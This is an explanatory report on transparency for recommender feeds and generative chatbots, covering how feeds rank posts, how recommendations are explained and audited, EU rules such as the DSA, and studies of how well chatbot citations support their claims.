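# Transparency tools for recommender systems and generative AI

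## What are these systems, and what would it mean to make them transparent?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of suggestions on Amazon. A generative model produces text, images, audio or video, and the most familiar kind is the language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Many people now get much of their news, entertainment and advice through these systems, but only the companies that run them can see much of how they work. Legislators, researchers and the companies themselves have developed tools to make the systems more transparent, including notes explaining why a post appeared, published source code, marks on AI-generated pictures, databases for researchers and outside audits. Each tool reveals one part of a system, so it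 helps to know the parts first.

### Building a feed

The details of any particular feed are usually confidential, but the general design is publicly known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaks. They found much the same sequence of stages across platforms: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same four stages.

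Moderation, in this narrow sense, is automated filtering. Classifiers remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. They do this once for all users. Candidate generation then narrows the millions of remaining items to the 500 or so that each user might want. On platforms where users follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Other platforms use a small, fast model to pick candidates, sometimes one trained to imitate the larger model used in the next stage.

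That larger model is the ranking model. For each candidate, it estimates the probabilities of a like, a reply, a share and other responses from the user. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), summarises the method as looking at how similar users responded to similar posts. Most of the evidence for "similar" is past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

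The company still needs a single order, so it combines the predictions into one score by a formula, the value model. In most large systems Thorburn and colleagues found this to be mainly a weighted sum, in which each probability is multiplied by a number that stands for how much the company values that response. The number is negative for responses that signal disapproval, such as a tap on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This". Take an invented feed that gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report to the moderators −100:

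score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) − 100 × P(report)

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is half as likely to like it as post A. If the weight for replies were 2.5, the two posts would tie, and if it were any lower, post A would rank first. The order also depends on some very small probabilities. If the chance of a report on post B rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000, its lead would disappear. Someone who sees only that B is above A can't tell which of these numbers led to that order.

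Real value models have more terms. Some are not predictions about the user, such as a penalty for posts that look like low-quality news. Companies also keep changing the weights. Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, and leaked documents show that a reshare then counted 30 times as much as a like. The next year the company noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second change backfired as well, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

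The final stage, re-ranking, adjusts the order of items for variety, because scoring each item separately can fill a feed with posts about the same dispute. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. The user sees the top of the adjusted list, with advertisements mixed in by a separate recommender. In practice the stages are less neatly separated, and some platforms filter at several points.

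### Producing a chatbot's answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. These are different from the weights in a value model, which are few and usually chosen by people. A language model has billions, and nobody sets them by hand. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers refine it for particular tasks with sample answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report, a growing share of the improvement in AI now comes from this "post-training".

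A chatbot's model receives more than the user's question. The company's software first adds a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and when to search the web. It may also add earlier parts of the conversation and stored facts about the user. If the chatbot searches, it first turns the question into a query. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search* gives the example of a user who asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT infers a rough location from the user's internet address and may send a search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco". Remembered details can also affect the results, and OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives saved locations as an example. Text from the pages found is then added to the model's input.

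The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Suppose the reply so far reads "The most popular place is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.4 to the start of one restaurant's name and 0.3 to the start of another's. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. This procedure doesn't have to produce a record of why one name was chosen. A chatbot will readily give a reason if asked, but it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of the text.

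### What outsiders can't see

Some of the opacity comes from the numbers inside these systems, which are hard to interpret. A technique that dominated the Netflix Prize, a contest begun in 2006 to improve film recommendations, found hidden attributes of films and matching preferences in viewers. The attributes might correspond to "funny" or "informative", but the algorithm labelled them only with arbitrary identifiers and predicted ratings just as well without the names. Today's systems use far more numbers. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes a model that picks advertisements, not ordinary posts, on Facebook and Instagram. It has trillions of parameters for representing things like users and ads, and billions more for the rest of the network. A complete printout of numbers like these would not explain anything to anyone, including Meta's engineers.

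Secrecy makes these systems harder to understand. A recommender learns from behavioural records that only the platform holds, and chatbot makers disclose little about the text they train on. Even with all the code, outsiders would lack the data they most need to rebuild either system.

Personalisation also makes these systems harder to understand, because every user sees a different output. A person who inspects one feed or one conversation learns almost nothing about what a million others got. A central point of *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) is that recommender systems' effects on a whole society don't show up at the level of the individual user. The same is true of a chatbot whose answers vary with location, memory and chance.

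These systems also change constantly. Facebook's reshare weight is one example, and ChatGPT's search is a more recent one. The makers of a browser extension that tracks ChatGPT's searches reported in Search Engine Land, a trade publication, that a field in the data sent to users' browsers had revealed four search pipelines that OpenAI doesn't document. The field then disappeared overnight from every account they monitor. They now guess the pipeline from the formatting of the results, and estimate that they are right about 98% of the time. They have a product to sell, so their claims call for some caution, but the episode is typical of how outsiders learn about such systems and how quickly that knowledge becomes outdated.

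Outsiders would like to know some things about social media platforms that even the companies have not yet found out. The platforms are what scientists call complex systems, and their effects come from users, creators and software adapting to one another. Narayanan doubts that engineers have much control over the results. Stray's *Show me the algorithm* reports on a workshop where one participant thought YouTube was too vast for any one person to understand what its algorithm is doing.

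### Feeds and chatbots are growing alike

Recommender systems and generative AI are increasingly similar machines. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube turned a pre-trained language model into a recommender. Each video gets a short string of codes, running from coarse to fine, that reflects its content and which other videos people watch along with it. The engineers add the codes to the model's vocabulary and train it further on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the training examples come from viewing histories and half from information about the videos, such as titles, descriptions and transcripts. After a last round of training on videos that users clicked, the model continues a viewing history with the codes of the next video, just as a chatbot continues a sentence. Like a chatbot, it sometimes makes things up, and under 5% of the codes it generates belong to no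 video. YouTube uses the model to find candidates. X, formerly Twitter, uses a transformer (the design behind modern language models) adapted from its chatbot Grok to do the ranking itself.

Others have merged the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages in one part of Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. In the live experiment, the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The single model still contains a value model, which adds up predicted scores using fixed weights. But its predictions imitate those of a larger "teacher" model, which the company refreshes daily and never uses to serve users directly. The serving model also keeps learning from recent interactions. An inspector with access only to the serving model would miss the teacher model, where its preferences came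 from.

Ranking weights may not stay fixed either. On the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, *MetaStrategy* (2026) uses a language model to adjust several ranking modules together for each request, so a user would learn little from a published list of weights. The old pipeline can remain partly in place, though. *TGR* (2026), another industrial system, swaps in generative models one stage at a time and still applies the existing safety and business-rule filters before users see the results.

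Chatbots are meanwhile becoming more like recommender systems. A chatbot that searches the web and names three restaurants has selected and ordered items for a user, as a recommender does. Liu and Wang (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, expect assistants to take over more of search, shopping, travel and access to content, along with the job of profiling each user. Questions about feeds, such as whether the operator favours its own partners, now apply to chatbot answers too.

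### Transparent to whom, about what?

Transparency is best understood as the degree to which a particular audience can find out a true and relevant answer to a particular question about a system. Suppose the company behind the invented feed publishes its weights of 1, 10 and −100. A creator who wants to know what the platform rewards learns a great deal. A user who wants to know why post B came first learns less, because the answer also depends on the probabilities predicted for that user. A researcher who wants to know whether the feed makes people angrier learns almost nothing.

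Explanation, interpretability and auditing are often confused with transparency. An explanation states why a system produced a particular output, and it is faithful if it names the actual causes. In the same feed, "We thought you might reply to this" would faithfully explain post B's position, while "We thought you would like this" would sound just as plausible but be wrong, because post A would rank higher on likes alone. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. Here it would mean finding out how the ranking model arrived at 0.03 for a reply. In an audit, someone other than the system's maker conducts a structured check of the system, or of claims about it, against a stated standard. If the company said that it pushes down posts that users tend to report, an auditor could test whether it does.

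Definitions of "transparency" vary widely. Stray reserves the word for disclosures that serve a purpose such as control or accountability, and calls the mere possibility of investigating a system "scrutability". The distinction matters because a company can make a system scrutable by releasing material that hardly anyone can use.

### A menu of things to disclose

People who demand transparency often don't specify what the company should hand over. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts the possibilities into documentation, data, code and research.

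Documentation describes a system in ordinary language. Some of it is personal, like Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" Personal documentation could also cover the interests and traits the platform has inferred about a user and what it inferred them from. Documentation of the whole system covers which kinds of content it promotes or pushes down and whether emergency settings are on during an election, and includes a public log of major changes. Documentation is the easiest item to provide, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

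The most useful data for checking these systems records what users were shown as well as what they clicked, since a thousand likes from two thousand viewers show much wider appeal than a thousand from two million. Releasing such data can compromise users' privacy. Differential privacy addresses this by adding carefully measured noise to totals so that nobody can pick out an individual, but the noise can also make it hard to repeat earlier studies. Stray and colleagues accept that privacy is a real constraint, but say that companies also use it as an excuse for withholding data.

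They rate publishing code as of little use by itself, though it sounds like the most radical option. A recommender has no single algorithm to publish, and what it does depends on the data it processes. A high weight on some type of post doesn't mean that users will see much of it, because hardly anyone may be posting it. Similarly, a practising algorithm auditor told Stray's workshop that nobody they knew of was seriously asking for the algorithm itself. Auditors wanted information about outcomes.

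Research ranges from studies that platforms run internally, through joint projects with academics, to experiments that outsiders design. Changing a feed for some users and comparing them with the rest can show whether the feed causes polarisation better than any quantity of records can. In the menu, audits are a structured form of research. A good audit could deliver most of the benefits of open code and open data without making either public, but in 2022 Stray and colleagues knew of no good example of a completed audit of a recommender.

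This list of transparency options was drawn up for recommenders, but it fits chatbots with small changes. For a chatbot, the documentation is a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The data includes training text and conversation logs, the code is mainly the model's weights, and the research is testing by outsiders.

### Who needs to know what

Users of a feed want to know why they see what they see, and creators want to know why their work does or doesn't reach people. Researchers need to know what many people saw over time, and ideally what would have happened under a different ranking. Stray describes adding a little randomness to everyone's ranking and recording the responses, so that one dataset can stand in for tests of many alternative rankings. This method can't capture slower effects, such as a post going viral or users changing their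 habits. Auditors need internal access and a standard to audit against, but it is far from obvious, for example, how many removed posts would be a good number. Regulators need evidence of harm across a population, in a form that can support a legal decision. One platform employee at Stray's workshop proposed that companies keep something like court records, noting what they considered each time they made a decision about ranking.

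*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences for generative AI in a survey of 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one. All three groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, but they differed in how much of this they thought their tools offered. On a 100-point scale, the average gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and either 17 (in the paper's text) or 19 (in a chart note) for builders. Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

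There is some reason to doubt the size of these gaps. The calculation subtracts the percentage of people who say a feature exists from a rescaled importance rating, which is a different kind of quantity. It also leaves out everyone who answered "don't know", which was 121 of the 400 respondents for independent audits. The policymakers were recruited largely through personal contacts. Still, a simpler result from the same survey points the same way: 29% of end-users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders. System cards therefore do little for most end-users, even if they help engineers.

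Needs also vary with the task. When the scenario changed from a low-stakes question to one about health, the share of end-users who chose limits on what a system should be used for as one of their three most useful features rose from 12% to 44%. For end-users, the largest gap was for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer. System prompts were among the largest gaps in all three groups.

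### Two directions, two laws

Söderlund and colleagues borrow a further distinction, between horizontal and vertical transparency, from David Heald, a scholar of public administration. For platforms, horizontal transparency means disclosure to users, such as a "why am I seeing this?" button, and vertical transparency means disclosure to oversight bodies, such as a risk assessment for a regulator. Söderlund and colleagues have more faith in the vertical kind because, they argue, only an overseer with access to data from the whole platform can detect harms that no single user could notice. Vertical transparency therefore depends heavily on the overseer's staff, skill and willingness to act.

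Their case study is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It covers services of all sizes but places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out these duties. The largest services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of widespread harm to, for example, fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, give researchers access to data, publish a database of advertisements and offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ChatGPT has been on the list of very large services since August 2026,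 classified as a search engine.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, sets strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk to people's safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament wanted to include the recommenders of the largest social media platforms in that class, but the final text left them out, so the DSA remains the main law on feed transparency. Generative models fall under separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks. Under Article 50, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. Smith and colleagues object to calling this a transparency rule and prefer the word "disclosure". In their survey, a third of the policymakers considered knowing that AI was involved a priority, compared with 13 to 15% of end-users and builders.

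## Can a feed explain its recommendations to the person who sees them?

Many platforms now offer a short note on why an item appeared. TikTok has "Why this video?" and Facebook has "Why am I seeing this post?" A good note would be true of that item and that user, and short enough to read while scrolling. Doing both is hard because the true reasons are often long.

### Three explanations of one video

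Most explanations of this kind refer to the user's own past behaviour, but they can pick out different parts of it. Take an invented user who has liked four videos, and a simple feed that scores each new video by adding up the support it gets from each like. A video about an outdoor pizza oven comes first and one about a bike tour comes second:

| Liked video | Support for pizza oven | Support for bike tour |
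|---|---|---|
| Camping trip | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Sourdough | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Fresh pasta | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Bike repair | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.70 |

An explanation by similarity names the past item that most resembles the new one. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of people who liked both videos by the number who liked at least one of them. If 100 people liked the pasta video or the pizza oven video and 40 of them liked both, the similarity is 0.4. If that is the highest of the four similarities, the note will read "Because you liked the video about fresh pasta". This method takes little computation and doesn't require the ranking model. But *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such measures rely on resemblance between items and not on how the recommender reached its decision.

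Another approach is to name the signals that contributed most to the recommendation's score. In this example, the camping video contributed the most, at 0.35. The table lists each signal's contribution, but a real ranking model has no such table, so engineers have to estimate the contributions. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single recommendation. SHAP divides the score among the signals using a rule from game theory, and takes much more computing.

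A counterfactual explanation identifies the past actions without which the recommendation would have been different. Without the like on the sourdough video, the pizza oven video scores 0.60 and the bike tour 0.65, so the bike tour comes first. Removing any other single like leaves the pizza oven on top. Removing the camping like would increase its lead from 0.20 to 0.25, because camping supported the bike tour more than the pizza oven. The three methods therefore attribute the same recommendation to different videos (pasta, camping and sourdough), and only the counterfactual method identifies the single like whose removal would change the recommendation.

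Subtraction works here because the invented feed only adds. In a real system, the user's likes also helped train the model. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore proposes a stricter test, which deletes the items named in the explanation from the user's history, retrains the model and checks whether it still recommends the same thing. Retraining a large recommender for every note is impractical. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) introduced ACCENT, which estimates the effect of deleting past actions and searches for a small set whose deletion would change the top recommendation.

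The sets of past likes used to explain a recommendation are often not very small. Cahlik and colleagues trained a recommender on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, and used seven methods to find which past films would have to be removed to push the top recommendation out of the user's top five. ACCENT did best, with an average of about 10 films. SHAP needed about 21, and for a quarter of users it failed to find a set of 50 or fewer. These averages leave out sets of one or two films, the ones a person could easily take in, but such sets made up at most 7% of the successes for any method. "Without these three likes you would not have seen this" is a good explanation when it is available, but it usually wasn't for this recommender.

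### Notes written afterwards

A language model can summarize a long list of films that led to a recommendation in one sentence. Cahlik and colleagues gave three small models a sample of these films and a sample of the rest of the user's history, with only genres and release years. The models wrote notes such as "(Because you watched) comedy and drama films from 1990s". The researchers then measured what share of the films behind the recommendation each note fitted, and how much better it fitted them than the user's other films.

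They conclude that the summaries stay grounded in the counterfactuals, but their figures support a less favourable reading. Even after further training, the average note fitted only about a third to a half of the decisive films. The average difference between its fit to the decisive films and to the rest was at most 0.22, where 1 would be perfect separation. One note, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", received full marks for its language but fitted 25% of the decisive films and 45% of the ones that hadn't mattered.

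Those notes at least started from the recommender's behaviour, but many others don't. According to *FIRE* (2025), a common approach trains a language model to imitate customer reviews and treats the result as an explanation. In one of its examples, a system produced a sentence about not being a big fan of Mel Gibson, which contains no information about why the software picked the item. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates explanations meant to communicate with users from those meant to expose the model's own logic, which engineers use to find faults. A platform can put a lot of work into explanations for users without having any that expose the model's logic.

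A recommender can be designed to give the reason for each recommendation along with it. *From latent factors to language* (2025) starts from a model that is interpretable by design and uses a language model only to word the explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) uses a recommender that walks through a graph of films, genres, actors and viewers. For each suggestion it outputs the path it took, for example from the user to *Interstellar*, which they had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and on to *Dark Water*. That path is a faithful explanation, although it links the two films only by a broad genre.

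Wardatzky and colleagues then had a language model write 18 types of explanation, some from prompts that included the path and some from prompts that left it out, so the model had to guess. They compared ratings of these explanations from 14 language models and 216 people. Neither the people nor the models reliably noticed when an explanation was factually wrong. This is a serious problem for platforms that rely on user feedback to improve their explanations, since users may well reward the most fluent ones.

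### Testing an explanation from outside

Outsiders can't retrain TikTok's model, but they can test whether a note is faithful by controlling what accounts do. A researcher creates two accounts with the same history, has one stop the behaviour that the note cites, and records the videos and notes that both receive. If the notes attribute videos to past comments, the account that stops commenting should get fewer of those videos and fewer of those notes than the other account. If only the notes change, comments probably have little effect on the ranking. If only the feed changes, the notes omit a real cause. The second account is needed for comparison because feeds also change by chance and over time.

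A simple way to test a feed's explanations is to check whether they cite something the account has never done. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the reasons it gave for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos recommended to it.

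The test detects only reasons that can't be true. A false "You watched similar videos" is much harder to detect, because every account has some viewing history. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of the overall share of TikTok's reasons that are false, which could be higher.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", were always included. Such a reason may be accurate, but it applies to everyone in the country, so it can't explain why one user there got the video and another didn't. *WhichTok?* (2026) lists the eight reasons they recorded. Five concern the user's behaviour: sharing, commenting on, liking or watching similar videos, or following an account. The other three are that the video is recent, popular in the country or of a length the user tends to like. With only eight reasons to choose from, TikTok could not give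 a very specific explanation even if it always chose correctly.

TikTok did hedge its explanations. When the feature launched, the trade publication Social Media Today noted that the reasons for a video "may include" those shown. That wording allows for an incomplete list, but not for citing a comment that the user never wrote. TikTok may have fixed the fault since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and that their findings hold only for a short time, so the 34% figure applies to the version that Mousavi and colleagues tested.

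### Understanding or trust?

*Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) examined what users make of these notes by showing 120 people scenarios with explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and their knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Alam and colleagues infer that better design won't be enough and that users need more education. That may be right, but the participants were rating scenarios and couldn't check whether an explanation was true, so even a well-informed person might rate TikTok's comment note highly.

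Explanations can also increase trust regardless of their content. *From latent factors to language* cites a study in which every type of explanation made adolescents trust educational recommendations more. If a true explanation and an empty one have the same effect, the added trust isn't evidence that people understand the system.

Even researchers who ask about understanding mostly measure whether people feel they understand. Wardatzky and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them understand why they saw a recommendation, which doesn't test whether they actually understood. A better test would be to have users predict what the feed will show if they unfollow an account or skip the next ten cooking videos, and then compare the predictions with what happens. Users can run a rough version of this test themselves if the platform gives them controls that work.

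### Acting on an explanation

Suppose a recommended video is labeled "You watched similar videos". A user who doesn't want more of these videos can skip them, or press a button such as "Not Interested", and see whether they stop appearing. If they do, the label was at least consistent with how the feed works. If they don't, the user can't tell whether the label was wrong or whether skipping and the button have little effect.

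Early evidence suggested that YouTube's feedback buttons had limited effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported on nearly 23,000 volunteers who had installed an extension that let them reject YouTube recommendations. The extension sent YouTube one type of feedback for each volunteer, or none for those in a control group. Compared with the control group, "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

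In the most careful recent test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied TikTok accounts. They recorded the messages in which the app reports what a user watches, and replayed them to TikTok as if they came from a new account. The copies got feeds about as personalised as the original's, so the researchers could treat otherwise identical accounts differently and compare the results.

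The researchers first trained each account's feed on cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and then watching every video on it that appeared among 200 in the feed. In a first experiment, they used copies of a cooking account to compare different responses to cooking videos. When they kept watching cooking videos, these made up 30.5% of the next 200. When they skipped them, the share was 16%. When they marked each one "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75%, statistically indistinguishable from that in the feed of an account with no history.

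So the button worked, at least for an automated account that pressed it every time. At 4.75%, each account had to mark only nine or ten videos. In the larger experiment, with five runs per topic, marking videos worked better than skipping them in 10 of 15 runs and about equally well in the rest. But many TikTok users may never find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video.

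Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a "relapse" if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting them:

| Topic | Share of feed after training | Share for an untrained account | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
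| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to stop gambling who watches a few betting clips in a weak moment would probably want the earlier "Not Interested" to count for more. The experiment shows that TikTok can give more weight to renewed watching than to an explicit request, and the app doesn't warn users of this.

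These results are consistent with complaints that the button does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues point out that an effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect. Real users are less persistent than the test accounts and have several interests at once. They may also rarely use the button. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research on several platforms, which found that few people adopt such controls, partly because they are hard to use and partly because they don't work well.

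### Editing the profile

Buttons under single videos make the user correct the feed one item at a time. Stray and colleagues wanted users to be able to see and correct what a platform has inferred about them. They give the example of a user who was shown an advertisement that began "COMING OUT? NEED HELP?" and would want to know whether the platform had guessed at their sexual orientation, and from what. They also note that users have "why not" questions about things they expected to see and didn't. A note attached to a recommended item can't answer those questions, because the missing items aren't in the feed.

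Platforms have begun to offer something similar. In December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user is interested in and lets them ask for more or less of each. In February 2026 Threads, a text-based network also owned by Meta, added "Dear Algo". Users write a public post describing what they want to see, and their feed adjusts for three days.

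An editable list is both an explanation and a control, so it is easier to check than a note. A user who removes "sports betting" and keeps getting betting clips has some evidence that the list doesn't drive the ranking, or that something else outweighs it. One person's experience is weak evidence, though, because the clips might have become rarer or more common for other reasons. A researcher could get much better evidence by copying an account, editing the list on one copy, typing a request on another, leaving a third alone and comparing the feeds. They could also check how long each change lasts after the user goes back to old habits.

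### What EU law requires

The strongest legal duty to explain individual items applies to advertisements. Under the DSA, platforms must tell users the main parameters that determined who would see each ad, and make this information accessible from the ad itself. Article 27 requires less for ordinary posts. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, the relative importance of those parameters, and why they suggest certain content. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from where the recommendations appear.

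The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026) that platforms don't have to list every parameter or disclose how they weight each one. A platform can therefore comply with Article 27 without publishing the weights in its value model or explaining why it recommended a particular post. Search engines don't have to include information about their parameters in their terms, and that exemption should also cover ChatGPT because the EU lists it as a search engine.

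Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer an option without profiling for each recommender system they run. Profiling means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A shop that shows all visitors its bestsellers isn't profiling them. A feed without profiling also gives users something to compare with their usual one, much as the untrained accounts did for Kaplan and colleagues. Someone whose personalised feed is full of fitness videos can switch and see how many remain.

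That comparison depends on how the platform presents the choice and what it does in the background. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in September 2026, addresses both. The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the GDPR is the EU's general privacy law. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled one and honour their choice. While the unprofiled option is on, the platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile the user. The EDPB's 2025 draft specified that a platform may not keep a profile up to date in case the user switches back, and that someone who switches several times a day should not be profiled during the unprofiled periods.

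Users may also have a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EDPB considers that showing someone particular content could sometimes be such a decision, and its draft guidelines gave job and housing recommendations as examples. The company would then owe the user meaningful information about the logic involved. This seems unlikely to apply to a feed of cooking videos.

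Companies resisted much of this. Meta called the draft's expectations for recommender systems "novel and unsupported", and objected both to equal presentation and to the ban on profiling while the unprofiled option is on. The consultation drew 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026), some respondents argued that a strict reading of the GDPR would put innovation in content curation at risk, while civil society groups wanted more caution because of the risks of large-scale personalisation. The EDPB kept both rules that Meta had opposed, but added that not all recommender systems pose risks and clarified that the ban covers profiling for the purpose of recommendations. It also accepted that platforms may use records of people's feed choices for other purposes if they have a separate legal basis.

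## Can a chatbot show how it reached an answer?

A chatbot can accompany an answer with links to web pages, matching passages from its training data, the reasoning it wrote before it answered and a record of the tools it used. This is much more than the single reason that fits in a note under a video, but all of it can look like an explanation without identifying what produced the answer.

### Cited sources

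When a chatbot searches the web, the model can generate links as it writes, or the company's software can add them afterwards. Neither method guarantees that a sentence came from the linked page. Suppose a chatbot writes "The museum is free on Sundays" and adds a link. The page may not exist, or it may be about a different museum. It may be the right museum's price list but show free entry only on the first Sunday of the month. Or it may fully support the sentence even though the model drew on another page or its training, in which case the link lets the user check the claim but doesn't show how the chatbot reached it.

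In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1 to 2% of the links the chatbots cited were made up. Chatbots much more often cite real pages that don't support the sentence they're attached to.

*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports the best-known figures, which are about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study, and the BBC led it. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies affected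 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited these figures in July 2026.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four of the six got more than 90% right. These higher scores can't show how much chatbots improved after the EBU's study. Choosing among five options is easier than answering freely, and in a smaller comparison scores fell by 16 to 17% on average when the options were removed. Each question also concerned a single detail, while the EBU's journalists graded whole answers, including their sources and context. In the newer study, more than 70% of the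 errors came from failing to find the right page, and chatbots that found it almost always answered correctly.

Other researchers have compared answers directly with the pages they link to. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports with citations. Oumi, an AI start-up, checked AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. All three groups, like Amani and colleagues, used language models or similar software as judges and checked samples by hand.

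| Study | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited facts in reports by 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 39–77% supported, depending on the model |
| Oumi | Correct AI Overviews written by Gemini 3 | 44% fully supported by their links |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | 57% supported |
| Amani and colleagues | Claims in chatbot answers that used web search | 30–46% supported by the nearest link |

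These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the products. They also depend on who or what checks the claims. In a sample of 100 health statements, people rated 67% as supported, while software rated only 54% as supported. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this difference, which raised their estimate from 47% to 57%, plus or minus about 12 points. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the page left it uncertain. They also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it, so some of the failures they counted are probably sentences the link was never meant to cover. Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94%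 for Claude with search.
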